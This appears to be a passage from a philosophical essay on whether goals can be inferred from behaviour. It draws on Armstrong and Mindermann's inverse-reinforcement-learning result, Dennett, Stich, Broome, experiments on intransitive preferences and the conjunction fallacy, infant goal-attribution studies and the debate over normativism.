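In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this result. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which uses computers to try to infer what people want from what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, which contains all the agent's biases and oversights, turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation.

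They allow the observer to know the whole policy, so watching for longer cannot help him. A "situation" can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy also covers how the agent changes with experience. The observer's task is to work backwards from the policy to the planner and the reward function. Unless he assumes something about the planner, any reward function at all will fit. Three pairs fit every policy, including Ana's:

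| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the same policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she most wants not to do |

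These are obviously silly, but even a sensible account of Ana has an opposite that fits her choices equally well. Suppose tea is worth 1 to her, cocoa 0.2 and water 0, and that she takes the best drink she can see but always overlooks the top shelf. On the opposite account, the values are −1, −0.2 and 0, and she takes the *worst* drink she can see but still overlooks the top shelf. On both accounts she chooses tea if it is on a lower shelf, and cocoa if the tea is on the top shelf and the cocoa is not. In general, any planner *p* has an anti-planner −*p*, which produces from a reward function *R* the policy that *p* would produce from −*R*. Applying −*p* to −*R* reverses the signs twice, so it gives the same policy as applying *p* to *R*.

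Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as a geologist normally would, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of them. A program can get Ana's policy from any pair that fits her by running the planner on the reward function. The shortest program for her policy is therefore hardly longer than the shortest program for any such pair. Once a program has the policy, it needs only a few more lines to write out any of the pairs in the table, so each of the silly pairs is about as simple as a pair that fits her can be. The opposite of a sensible pair adds only a couple of minus signs to the sensible pair's program.

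This depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair has the one-character code "0". The proofs cover only languages in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. A minus sign is still extra code, which gives the sensible pair a slight advantage if the language's basic search command finds the largest number. If the command finds the smallest number instead, the advantage goes to the account on which Ana hates tea, because each pair is the opposite of the other.

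Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They reason that a sensible account of someone's planner has to record the size of every bias, including how it varies from case to case. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also have to specify what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

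People nevertheless agree fairly well about what those around them want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The beliefs about reward functions could be ordinary empirical ones, but a belief about what counts as roughly rational looks more like a norm. Armstrong and Mindermann also compare the gap between behaviour and reward to David Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. That comparison is misleading, because what Ana wants is a further fact about her, not a claim about what ought to happen, and the proof shows only that her behaviour does not determine it.

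### Perfect rationality comes cheap

Assuming that Ana is rational would rule out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but not the greedy one, under which she wants to do exactly what she does. McGregor and colleagues prove results of this kind for a very broad class of systems. Inspired by Dennett, they ask when one can treat a system as if it were a perfectly rational agent, and they leave open whether it is one.

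In their framework, a system receives signals and produces actions one step at a time, possibly at random. To interpret it, a theorist imagines an environment that sometimes gives a success signal, which the system cannot detect. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

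Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because the theorist can imagine an environment where success never comes and all behaviour is therefore equally good, and so optimal. The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) sets out in full a less trivial construction, which works for any system that behaves deterministically. In the imagined environment, each step has a three-in-four chance of success as long as the system does exactly what it actually does. After any other action, success becomes permanently impossible. The actual system's chance of failing through the first *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the system is certain to succeed eventually. A system that first acts differently on its third action, for example, has had only three chances, so it fails with probability 1/64. The actual behaviour is therefore the only optimal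 one.

No such environment exists for random behaviour. If a system tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, its chance of success is the average of its chances if it always went left and if it always went right. At least one of these does as well as tossing the coin, so tossing the coin is never the only optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues note an exception for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits has to take the second one but cannot remember whether she has passed any. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses them all. Her best policy is to turn off with probability 0.5 at each exit, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of success.

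The proof about deterministic systems shows that, for each system, some imagined environment singles out its behaviour. Very different environments can fit the same behaviour equally well, so the proof does not give each system one correct interpretation. It also follows that an observer could not recognise agents by any distinctive kind of behaviour. A rock lying on a beach behaves optimally for something that believes it must lie still or lose any chance of success. Dennett declined to count his lectern as a believer because ascribing beliefs and desires to it added nothing to what the audience could already predict. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no counterpart to this test and cannot rank one permissible interpretation above another, though they doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent by the belief that it must act exactly as it does.

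### Maurice's holidays

The axioms of decision theory seem to require more than this, since they rule out cycles of preference. John Broome argued that they require nothing until someone decides what counts as the same outcome. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, first published in 1993, he criticizes a view descended from Hume that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans accept no further constraint, while moderate Humeans also hold, as decision theorists generally do, that some patterns of preference are irrational.

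Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, and not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore has four outcomes in mind, and he ranks them consistently:

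1. staying at home, having turned down Rome;
2. going to Rome;
3. going mountaineering;
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering.

Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but anyone could offer one like it. Transitivity constrains choices only if the same outcome appears in more than one of them. If we describe each outcome partly by what the agent turned down to get it, then three choices between pairs involve six different outcomes, and no set of such choices can be inconsistent. Davidson's tenant defended her preferences among three houses in the same way.

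Broome saw two ways to give transitivity some content. One is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent where a difference gives no reason for preference. Either rule could count cowardice as a reason, but not one offer's arrival on a Tuesday. But both rules imply that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which Humeans deny. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must become extreme ones or give up Humeanism.

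James Dreier tried to save the moderate view by asking Maurice whether he would prefer mountaineering or staying at home after turning down Rome, a choice he could never face. If he prefers the second, as his ranking implies, his fine distinction is genuine. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) rejects this test because someone could make the same three choices for another good reason and fail it. For example, going to Rome might make her homesick only when she could have stayed at home, and she might prefer mountaineering to staying at home in any case. The article's own answer is that decision theorists assume the description of a choice already includes everything the agent cares about, so their theory cannot determine whether a description is legitimate.

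That may protect Maurice from a charge of irrationality, because what he cares about then settles which outcomes he faces. But it does not help someone trying to find out what he cares about. An interpreter who knows only Maurice's choices could describe him as a consistent man who dislikes cowardice, or as a man with three inconsistent preferences. To decide between these descriptions, the interpreter needs some view about which differences a person might plausibly care about.

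Susan Hurley applied the point to interpretation in *Natural Reasons* (1989), where she asked which preferences an interpreter can ascribe to anyone at all, rather than which preferences are rational, as Broome did. She argued that formal requirements such as consistency cannot constrain interpretation by themselves, because an interpreter who may invent any distinction he likes will never find an inconsistency. He also needs substantive limits on what people can intelligibly care about.

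Lewis reached a similar conclusion in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He observed that if attitudes only have to fit behaviour, an interpreter can ascribe bizarre desires to someone and compensate with bizarre beliefs. The account on which Ana wants to avoid tea and thinks it is on the right is an example. Lewis answered that some contents are more eligible than others because they concern more natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Other things being equal, we should say that someone wants a long life rather than that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday. He presented this as part of charity, as a presumption about what it is reasonable to believe and want.

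### Breaking the tie without norms

A defender of descriptive accounts can reply that these results all concern behaviour, and there is more to an agent than its behaviour. Suppose three robots make tea in exactly the same way. The first follows a list that gives a movement for each situation. The second stores a positive number for each drink, works out what each action would lead to, and picks the action whose result has the highest number. The third does the same with negative numbers, but picks the lowest. An observer would have to open the robots up to tell the first from the other two. This is a good reason to think that "she wants nothing and just produces this policy" is an ordinary but false hypothesis about Ana.

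Looking inside the robots helps less in settling whether the one with negative numbers wants tea or hates it. An engineer would probably call its numbers costs and say that both robots that compare outcomes are trying to make tea. That seems right, but only because we count a state as a desire for tea if it tends to get the robot tea. Fodor could describe this tendency as a causal law, as he did the link between wanting and acting in people, but the account still has to include it before we can tell from the wiring what the robot wants.

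People's desires affect their feelings as well as their choices. If Ana hated tea but kept choosing it, we might expect her to feel distress when she drank it and relief when the tin was empty. Evidence about these feelings, from her brain if not her behaviour, could count for or against the perverse account. But a state counts as relief partly because it tends to follow when something unwanted stops, so in using this evidence we again assume some fit between her attitudes.

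Lewis's appeal to natural properties helps with different cases. It counts against ascribing to an agent the desire to do exactly what it does, or to a rock the belief that it must lie still, because these contents are gerrymandered. It might do so without any norm, if whether a property is natural depends on the world and not on what people ought to want. But wanting tea and wanting to avoid tea concern the same property, so naturalness gives no reason to ascribe one rather than the other.

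Empirical knowledge of what people usually want would settle most everyday cases, but it is hard to explain how anyone acquired it, since each earlier observation of what somebody wanted faced the same problem. Perhaps nobody had to acquire it, because natural selection gave infants a tendency to see others as pursuing food and avoiding injury. Such a tendency can be reliable without being a norm.

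Biology also offers evidence that doesn't assume what anyone wants. Animals whose hunger made them avoid food would not have survived, which is a reason to treat hunger as a desire for food rather than an aversion to it. A related proposal is that human biases might turn out to be rational in the environment of our ancestors. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That is a fair objection to inferring all of Ana's desires from her ancestry, which is no guide to whether she wants tea or cocoa. But a few basic desires may be enough to show whether her planner pursues her desires or acts against them. If hunger is a desire for food, and it leads her to eat, then she pursues at least some of what she wants. An interpreter could still say that she pursues food but does the opposite of what she wants in everything else. That interpretation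 would need an extra clause for the exception, so simplicity would finally count against it.

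## How much irrationality goal ascription can tolerate

Even if hunger shows that Ana pursues some of what she wants, she may pursue it badly. She forgets things, miscalculates and sometimes eats what she knows will make her ill. Dennett started by assuming perfect rationality and revised downwards. His critics doubt that anyone starts with that assumption, and psychologists have found lapses regular enough to predict.

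### The lemonade stand

Stich put the objection to Dennett in 1981, using the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a dangerous spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he made a mistake working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window and knew that its gravity affected the craft, but forgot to allow for it. People give such explanations all the time, and could hardly excuse or blame one another without them. But an ideally rational system would never forget to allow for the asteroid, so if "belief" meant a state of an ideally rational system, nobody could explain the accident this way.

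Desires raise the same problem. Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar and gobbles it down. Brown collects spiders, and although he dislikes hot weather, he spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada desert. Smith's desire is irrational, and although Brown's is not, it would be odd to say that he *ought* to want the spider. If creatures had only the desires they ought to have, Smith would not want the chocolate and Brown would not want the spider, but both plainly do.

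Dennett wrote that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different priorities, and only later question his rationality. Stich replies with the example of a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little change at a lemonade stand. Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

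Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, filled in the details of the example. The sign says 12 cents a glass, the customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back a dime and a penny. He has obviously made a mistake, but his belief is less clear. He may think 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he has handed over 13 cents, or he may have lost track of the price. Asking him may not help, because he may correct himself at once. Dennett thought the full explanation of such a slip belongs to the design stance, and that there may be no fact about exactly which false belief the boy had.

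That seems right about the boy's beliefs, but it does not extend to his goals. He was trying to sell lemonade and give the correct change, and we have to say so in order to call the 11 cents a mistake. In the same essay, Dennett says he uses "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, without tying it permanently to the rules of logic or to whatever evolution favours. He therefore does not have to require believers to accept every consequence of their beliefs. But his assumption is also harder to test, because he can revise what counts as rational when a counterexample turns up.

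Stich's best evidence against an ideal standard is a pair of cases about blame. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that causes an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of trouble, but the theorem needed to derive it became available only six months after the accident. Otto has the simpler job of ordering an evacuation if the red light flashes. It flashes and he does nothing. He says he had memorised the plan, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order.

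Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed. Oscar's excuse is excellent, but nobody would accept Otto's. People would suspect that Otto was asleep, had never learned the plan or had a sinister motive. Stich thinks the difference is that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. On his view, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that it is raining. The similarity includes the inferences the state enters into. So we measure other people against ourselves, and we can easily ascribe beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes.

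Stich also considers a compromise on which Dennett keeps the ideal but allows many imperfect versions of it, each with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning. He prefers this "soft line" to insisting on the ideal, but thinks the ideal then plays no role. His own account still supports a modest version of the coherence claim. He says people take themselves to be roughly rational, so anything similar enough to them to have recognisable beliefs will look roughly rational too. His account also faces Fodor and Lepore's objection about beliefs that an interpreter could not express.

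### Humanity and minimal rationality

In 1973 Grandy proposed a weaker version of charity, the principle of humanity, which sets a similar standard. An interpreter who follows it tries to make the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he is not a philosopher. A philosopher in the garden, whom Paul cannot see, is drinking the only martini at the party. An interpreter trying to make Paul's beliefs true would say that he meant the man in the garden, but one following Grandy's principle would say that Paul made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him.

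The principle of humanity excuses errors that come from a person's position, but it sets no standard for how well that person must reason. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, finds two demands in Davidson's early papers. One is to interpret people as being as rational as possible, and the other is to interpret them as rational enough to pass some threshold. Christopher Cherniak worked out a version of the second demand in the 1980s. Under his "minimal rationality", an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, resolve some of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs, and take some of the actions that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires.

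Cherniak's reason is that agents have limited time and memory. Checking 138 logically independent beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false, would take 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe. Ana has far more than 138 beliefs, so she could not check them all this way before making tea.

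Limited agents also have to break some norms to keep others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alison McIntyre's argument that it can be more rational to act against one's overall judgement than to follow it, because hurried or faulty deliberation may have produced that judgement. In Stich's example, an animal that falls ill once after eating something may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous. This generalisation is poor reasoning, and most of the resulting beliefs will be false, but we can still say that the animal is trying to avoid poison.

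Cherniak's condition requires only "some" inferences, which is vague, and it does not require any particular one. In 1990, Stich followed him in imagining people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. Ludwig answers that nothing in the story makes these people massively incoherent, so it does not count against the claim that attitudes come in largely rational patterns. He also doubts that the story makes sense. If one of these people could prove difficult theorems about the tea and the sugar, but could not get from "the tea and the sugar are on the left" to "the tea is on the left", we would have no reason to think that he understood "and". Ludwig's second reply shows that the tolerance for error is uneven. Someone can miss any number of a belief's remote consequences and still have the belief, but missing one immediate consequence may be enough to make us doubt that they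 have it.

### Delusions and isolated failures

People with the Capgras delusion say that someone close to them, often a husband or wife, has been replaced by an identical impostor. They maintain this despite overwhelming evidence, and many never go looking for the missing person. Some philosophers conclude that they do not really believe it. Lisa Bortolotti disagrees in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009). She argues that prejudiced and superstitious people also ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they say, and that nobody denies that they have beliefs. Ascribing the belief is also useful because it explains why a man has become suspicious of a woman he used to trust.

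John Campbell argues more generally in *Causation in Psychology* (2020) that Davidson can't hold both that reasons are causes and that rationality is constitutive of psychological explanation. Campbell follows Hume in holding that, in principle, anything can cause anything. A belief could therefore cause any other mental state, even one it gives no reason for, and Campbell describes cases where beliefs have such irrational effects.

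According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell and Bortolotti assume that a person has a certain belief, and then show that it is irrationally related to his other states. This passes over Davidson's question of what entitles anyone to ascribe that belief in the first place. We say that a man with Capgras delusion has a belief about his wife because he recognises her face, remembers their wedding, and knows that wives are people and that impostors deceive. If his use of "wife" and "impostor" were as disordered as this one belief, we could not say what the belief was.

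This is a good answer to the claim that delusions refute Davidson, who always allowed for lapses against a rational background. The entry also says that sceptics undermine their own challenge, because nobody can understand it without interpreting them charitably. This does not follow, because the need for charity shows at most that Campbell's readers must treat Campbell as largely rational. The question was whether everything with a mind must be largely rational.

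A better challenge would describe a system that is irrational throughout. Gibson attempts this with a module (roughly, a separable working part of the mind) modelled on Freud's "id". In Freud's account of infancy, a wish for food can produce a hallucination of being fed, which does nothing to relieve the hunger. Davidson's account of the divided mind cannot accommodate such a module, because he required the attitudes within each part to fit together. Even if Freud was wrong, rationality is not necessary for having attitudes if such a module is scientifically possible.

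An observer could identify the module's wishes, since each produces an image of what is wished for. But this link alone would not distinguish a wish for milk from a mechanism that turns stomach signals into pictures of milk. It seems more like a wish if the same hunger makes the infant cry, suck and settle when fed. In that case the module is an irrational part of an infant who mostly pursues what it wants, so it looks less like a counterexample. The argument is most vulnerable to the objection, which Gibson considers, that such a module has no attitudes at all.

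### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity is an exact norm, so experimenters can look for violations. Ludwig gives the usual reason for thinking violations are irrational. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, someone could keep charging her a penny to swap each drink for one she prefers, indefinitely.

In the 1950s Davidson ran experiments on choice himself, working with the philosopher Patrick Suppes, the psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Jacob Marschak to test theories descended from Ramsey's. Davidson, Suppes and Siegel needed an event that people would treat as exactly as likely to happen as not. They used a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, and nobody had a favourite because the syllables were meaningless.

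Davidson described a later study in "Psychology as Philosophy". People chose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeated this over several sessions. The options were too complicated for them to remember their earlier answers, and they were not paid until the end. At first some of their choices were circular, but the circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. More surprisingly, when Davidson took each person's real preference to be whatever she chose most often over all the sessions, there were almost no circles even at the start. It looked as if people had stable values that their choices expressed better with practice. He could not find a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

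Davidson also came to doubt what such experiments could test. To find a real violation of transitivity, an experimenter would have to show that someone preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time, and had not changed her mind. He did not think anyone could say clearly what would show this, because we make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes.

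In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tried to produce circular preferences using five gambles. The first offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later one added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded slices of a circle, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He screened 18 students and selected the 8 who seemed most prone to circular preferences, and each of them chose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart. They therefore preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

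Tversky's explanation was that the students ignored the chances of winning when these were nearly the same, and otherwise chose by them. On this explanation, the students wanted more money and a better chance of getting it. We can still ascribe these goals to them even though their preferences run in a circle, and we couldn't make sense of the circle without those goals. But we can no longer say how much a student valued each gamble overall, because no set of five numbers fits the choices.

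It may not even be true that the students' preferences were intransitive. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that researchers had misread inconsistent choices. Suppose Ana's tastes vary from day to day, and she is equally likely to wake up with any of these rankings:

- tea, cocoa, water;
- cocoa, water, tea;
- water, tea, cocoa.

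She will choose tea over cocoa, cocoa over water, and water over tea, each on two days out of three. Her majority choices form a circle, but her preferences are transitive each day.

This explanation can't account for every pattern of choices, so experimenters can test it. No single ranking can put tea above cocoa, cocoa above water and water above tea, so Ana can have at most two of these three preferences on any one day. The three probabilities can then add up to at most 2. Hers add up to exactly 2, but if each were 0.9, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which applies the test to language models' choices between moral principles, explains that with five or fewer options, constraints of this sort are enough to tell whether some mixture of rankings could produce a given set of probabilities.

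A different test, weak stochastic transitivity, assumes one fixed ranking and requires only that people choose the higher-ranked option at least half the time. Someone can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose Ana chose tea over cocoa 90 per cent of the time, cocoa over water 90 per cent of the time and tea over water 60 per cent of the time. Her majority choices would fit a single ranking. But no mixture of rankings would fit, because her probabilities of choosing tea over cocoa, cocoa over water and water over tea would add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and a mixture allows at most 2. She would also fail moderate stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines this as requiring the probability of choosing tea over water to be at least as high as that of choosing tea over cocoa or cocoa over water, whichever is lower.

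Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many were consistent with transitive preferences. This does not prove that the preferences were transitive, since a mixture of rankings can fit many patterns of choice and Tversky's rule may explain the same choices. An interpreter can describe the students as having steady goals and a crude rule for pursuing them, or as having transitive preferences that keep changing, and on both accounts they want to win money. The second account divides each student's time more finely, much as Maurice escaped the charge of intransitivity by describing his outcomes more finely.

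### Mistakes about cards and bank tellers

In *Irrationality*, Samuels and Stich (2015) describe the influential view that much human reasoning falls short of rational standards because people rely on rules of thumb. One experiment uses four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Students have to find out whether every card with a vowel also has an odd number, turning over no more cards than they need. Many turn over the E and the 5, but they should turn over the E and the 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, while any letter behind the 5 is consistent with it.

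Ludwig replies that the experimenters can identify this as an error only because they already credit the students with a great deal of sense. They assume that the students understand the instructions, want the right answer and pick the cards they think will help. Some students may also have read the rule slightly differently. If a card sharp says, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace," listeners will assume that all the aces have the mark, and a student who read the experimenters' rule the same way would have reason to check the 5.

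Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known example, from 1983, is about belief. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. This answer, an example of the conjunction fallacy, cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

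A charitable interpreter might suppose that the students took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, but this explains only some of their answers. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still chose the second. But the form of the question makes a large difference. In a problem about a health survey, 65 per cent committed the fallacy when estimating percentages, but only 25 per cent did when estimating how many of 100 people fell into each group. *Rethinking Rationality* discusses the evolutionary psychologists' view that the mind contains specialised reasoning mechanisms, and their evidence that people can do much better when a task has the right form.

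We can still ascribe other beliefs to the students who commit the fallacy. They believe that Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, which is why they make the mistake. It is less clear whether they hold the mistaken belief about probability. A student who ranks "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", but sees the error as soon as someone explains it, may have been judging how well each description suited her. Like the lemonade seller, he may have had no definite belief about the probabilities. If he still bets on the wrong option after hearing the explanation, it is harder to deny that he believes it is more probable, but there is also more reason to doubt that he understood the explanation.

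Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett suggested in 1983 that nobody should call people irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead. Tversky's rule about gambles and the proposal that people judge Linda by resemblance both meet this standard. These accounts predict mistakes from a person's goals and beliefs, which Dennett had said the intentional stance could not do.

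### What observers expect

Psychologists have also studied whether people expect rationality when they ascribe goals. *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (György Gergely and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which infants watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. In some trials the small circle still jumped, and in others it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so the experimenters concluded that the infants expected the circle to take the most efficient route to its goal. Other infants, who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, did not look longer at the jump.

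In a 1999 follow-up, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found the effect at nine months but not at six. Later experiments found signs of it in younger infants under some conditions. Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke reported in 2013 that three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for things well, looked longer at an inefficient reach only if they had first worn sticky mittens that let them pick up objects. Some caution about infant studies is reasonable, because in 2024 a large collaboration of laboratories could not reproduce a related finding, that infants prefer a character who helps another reach its goal to one who gets in the way.

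Adults' expectations are easier to measure. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), showed people a film of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals. The film stopped partway, and viewers rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal. If the dot went round a wall when it could have used a gap, that counted against any goal on the far side of the gap. The researchers then built models that work out which paths an approximately rational agent would take to each goal, and use this to infer the goal from the observed path. The best model, which allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, made predictions that correlated with people's ratings at above 0.9 in the first experiment.

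These studies are good evidence that people assume efficiency when they ascribe goals, but they do not show that anything with goals must be efficient. Observers ascribed goals to the circles and the dot, which had none. The studies also do not show that observers are applying a norm. An infant may simply expect things that move in a certain way to take short paths, as it expects unsupported objects to fall.

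### When choices stop carrying information

Baker and his colleagues did not assume that agents always take the best option. They used a standard formula for noisy choice, on which the probability of an action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(β*V*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*V*(*b*)),

where *V* is the value of an action to the agent and the sum runs over all the actions *b* that she could take. The number β measures how closely her choices follow her values. If β is very large she almost always takes the best option, and if it is zero she picks at random.

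Suppose Ana repeatedly chooses between tea and cocoa, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want tea (worth 1 to her, with cocoa worth 0) or cocoa (the reverse). If she wants tea, she will choose it with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 1). Each choice of tea multiplies the odds that she wants tea by exp(β), and each choice of cocoa divides them by the same factor. The table gives the number of choices an observer would typically need to see to reach odds of 99 to 1 if she wants tea.

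| β | Chance that she takes tea | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 920 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

Ana can therefore be very unreliable and still reveal what she wants. At β = 1 she takes the wrong drink more than a quarter of the time, yet ten or so choices are enough to identify her goal. Her behaviour carries some information at any β above zero, although the number of choices needed grows quickly as β falls. Observers who overestimate her rationality will also go wrong. If β is really 1 and an observer assumes that it is 5, then the first time Ana takes cocoa he will conclude, at odds of 148 to 1, that she wants cocoa.

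Lapses can be informative. If Ana always took tea, her choices would show that she preferred it but not by how much. At moderate values of β, she lapses more often when the options are close in value, so the frequency of her lapses indicates the size of the difference. But her choices reveal only β multiplied by that difference, so she may choose the same way whether she is careless and strongly prefers tea or careful and slightly prefers it.

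The formula also allows β to be negative, in which case agents tend towards what they value less. If β is −1 and Ana values cocoa at 1 and tea at 0, she will take tea 73.1 per cent of the time, just as she would if β were 1 and the two values were swapped. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-planner with some noise added. Observers who use the formula normally assume that β is positive, so they already presuppose that agents tend towards what they value. They can then estimate from experience how strong that tendency is.

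Some kinds of irrationality cannot be treated as noise. If each drink has a fixed value, the formula cannot produce majority choices that run in a circle, whatever the value of β. If someone takes tea over cocoa 73.1 per cent of the time, and cocoa over water equally often, the formula implies that they take tea over water about 88 per cent of the time. To describe Tversky's students, an observer would need to add a rule like his or let the students' values change.

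An agent with a β of zero may still have goals. Ana might have a tremor so severe that her hand lands on either tin at random. Nobody could tell from her reaching which drink she wants, but she could still ask for tea, look disappointed at the cocoa and thank whoever swapped it. If her words, feelings and attention were also unrelated to tea, a functionalist would say that she had no desire for it, because no state of hers would play the role of that desire. Searle, who thinks that conscious states could exist without any behaviour, would say that she might still want tea and that nobody else could tell.

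## Whether the required coherence is a norm

Suppose nobody can want tea unless her thoughts, words and movements mostly fit together. That would establish the coherence claim but not the norm claim, because many things need a certain structure to be what they are without being obliged to have it, as a triangle needs three sides. Davidson thought attitudes were different. In 1974 he wrote of "the irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude", which Yoo, in *The Normativity of Intentionality*, describes as the linchpin of Davidson's account.

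A biologist can find out whether fish sleep without judging how good or rational anything is. Normativists, as *Resisting normativism in psychology* (Rey 2007) explains, hold that nobody can find out whether Ana *thinks* that fish sleep without making a judgement of that kind about her.

### Attitudes defined by what they require

Part of the case for normativism comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Jacob (2001), in *Is meaning intrinsically normative?*, explains Kripke's problem using the French word *chien*. Suppose a speaker tends to call dogs *chien* and, at dusk, foxes too. Only one of these tendencies is a mistake, but a list of her tendencies does not show which. Fodor tried to solve a similar problem by making one causal connection depend on another. Normativists think the solution has to mention what is correct.

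In *Normativism defended*, Wedgwood (2007) holds that principles of correctness and rationality define every concept and every kind of attitude. To have the concept *and*, Ana must be disposed to make certain basic inferences, such as from "the tea and the sugar are on the left" to "the tea is on the left". She may also be disposed to forget the last item in any long list. Wedgwood can say that only the first disposition is part of her grasp of the concept, because only the first is rational.

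He treats irrationality as the result of interference. Sugar kept in a plastic bag is soluble even if it never dissolves, and Ana may likewise be disposed to draw a conclusion but fail to draw it because she is tired. Philosophers who reject some law of logic on theoretical grounds are not counterexamples either, since they usually go on reasoning much as other people do. This account works well for tiredness but is less convincing for the students who misjudged the probabilities about Linda, because nothing unusual seems to have interfered with their reasoning.

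A disposition to be coherent does not by itself make coherence a norm. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but a lump that stays dry violates no norm. Wedgwood's account is normative because he thinks nobody can say which dispositions matter without calling them rational.

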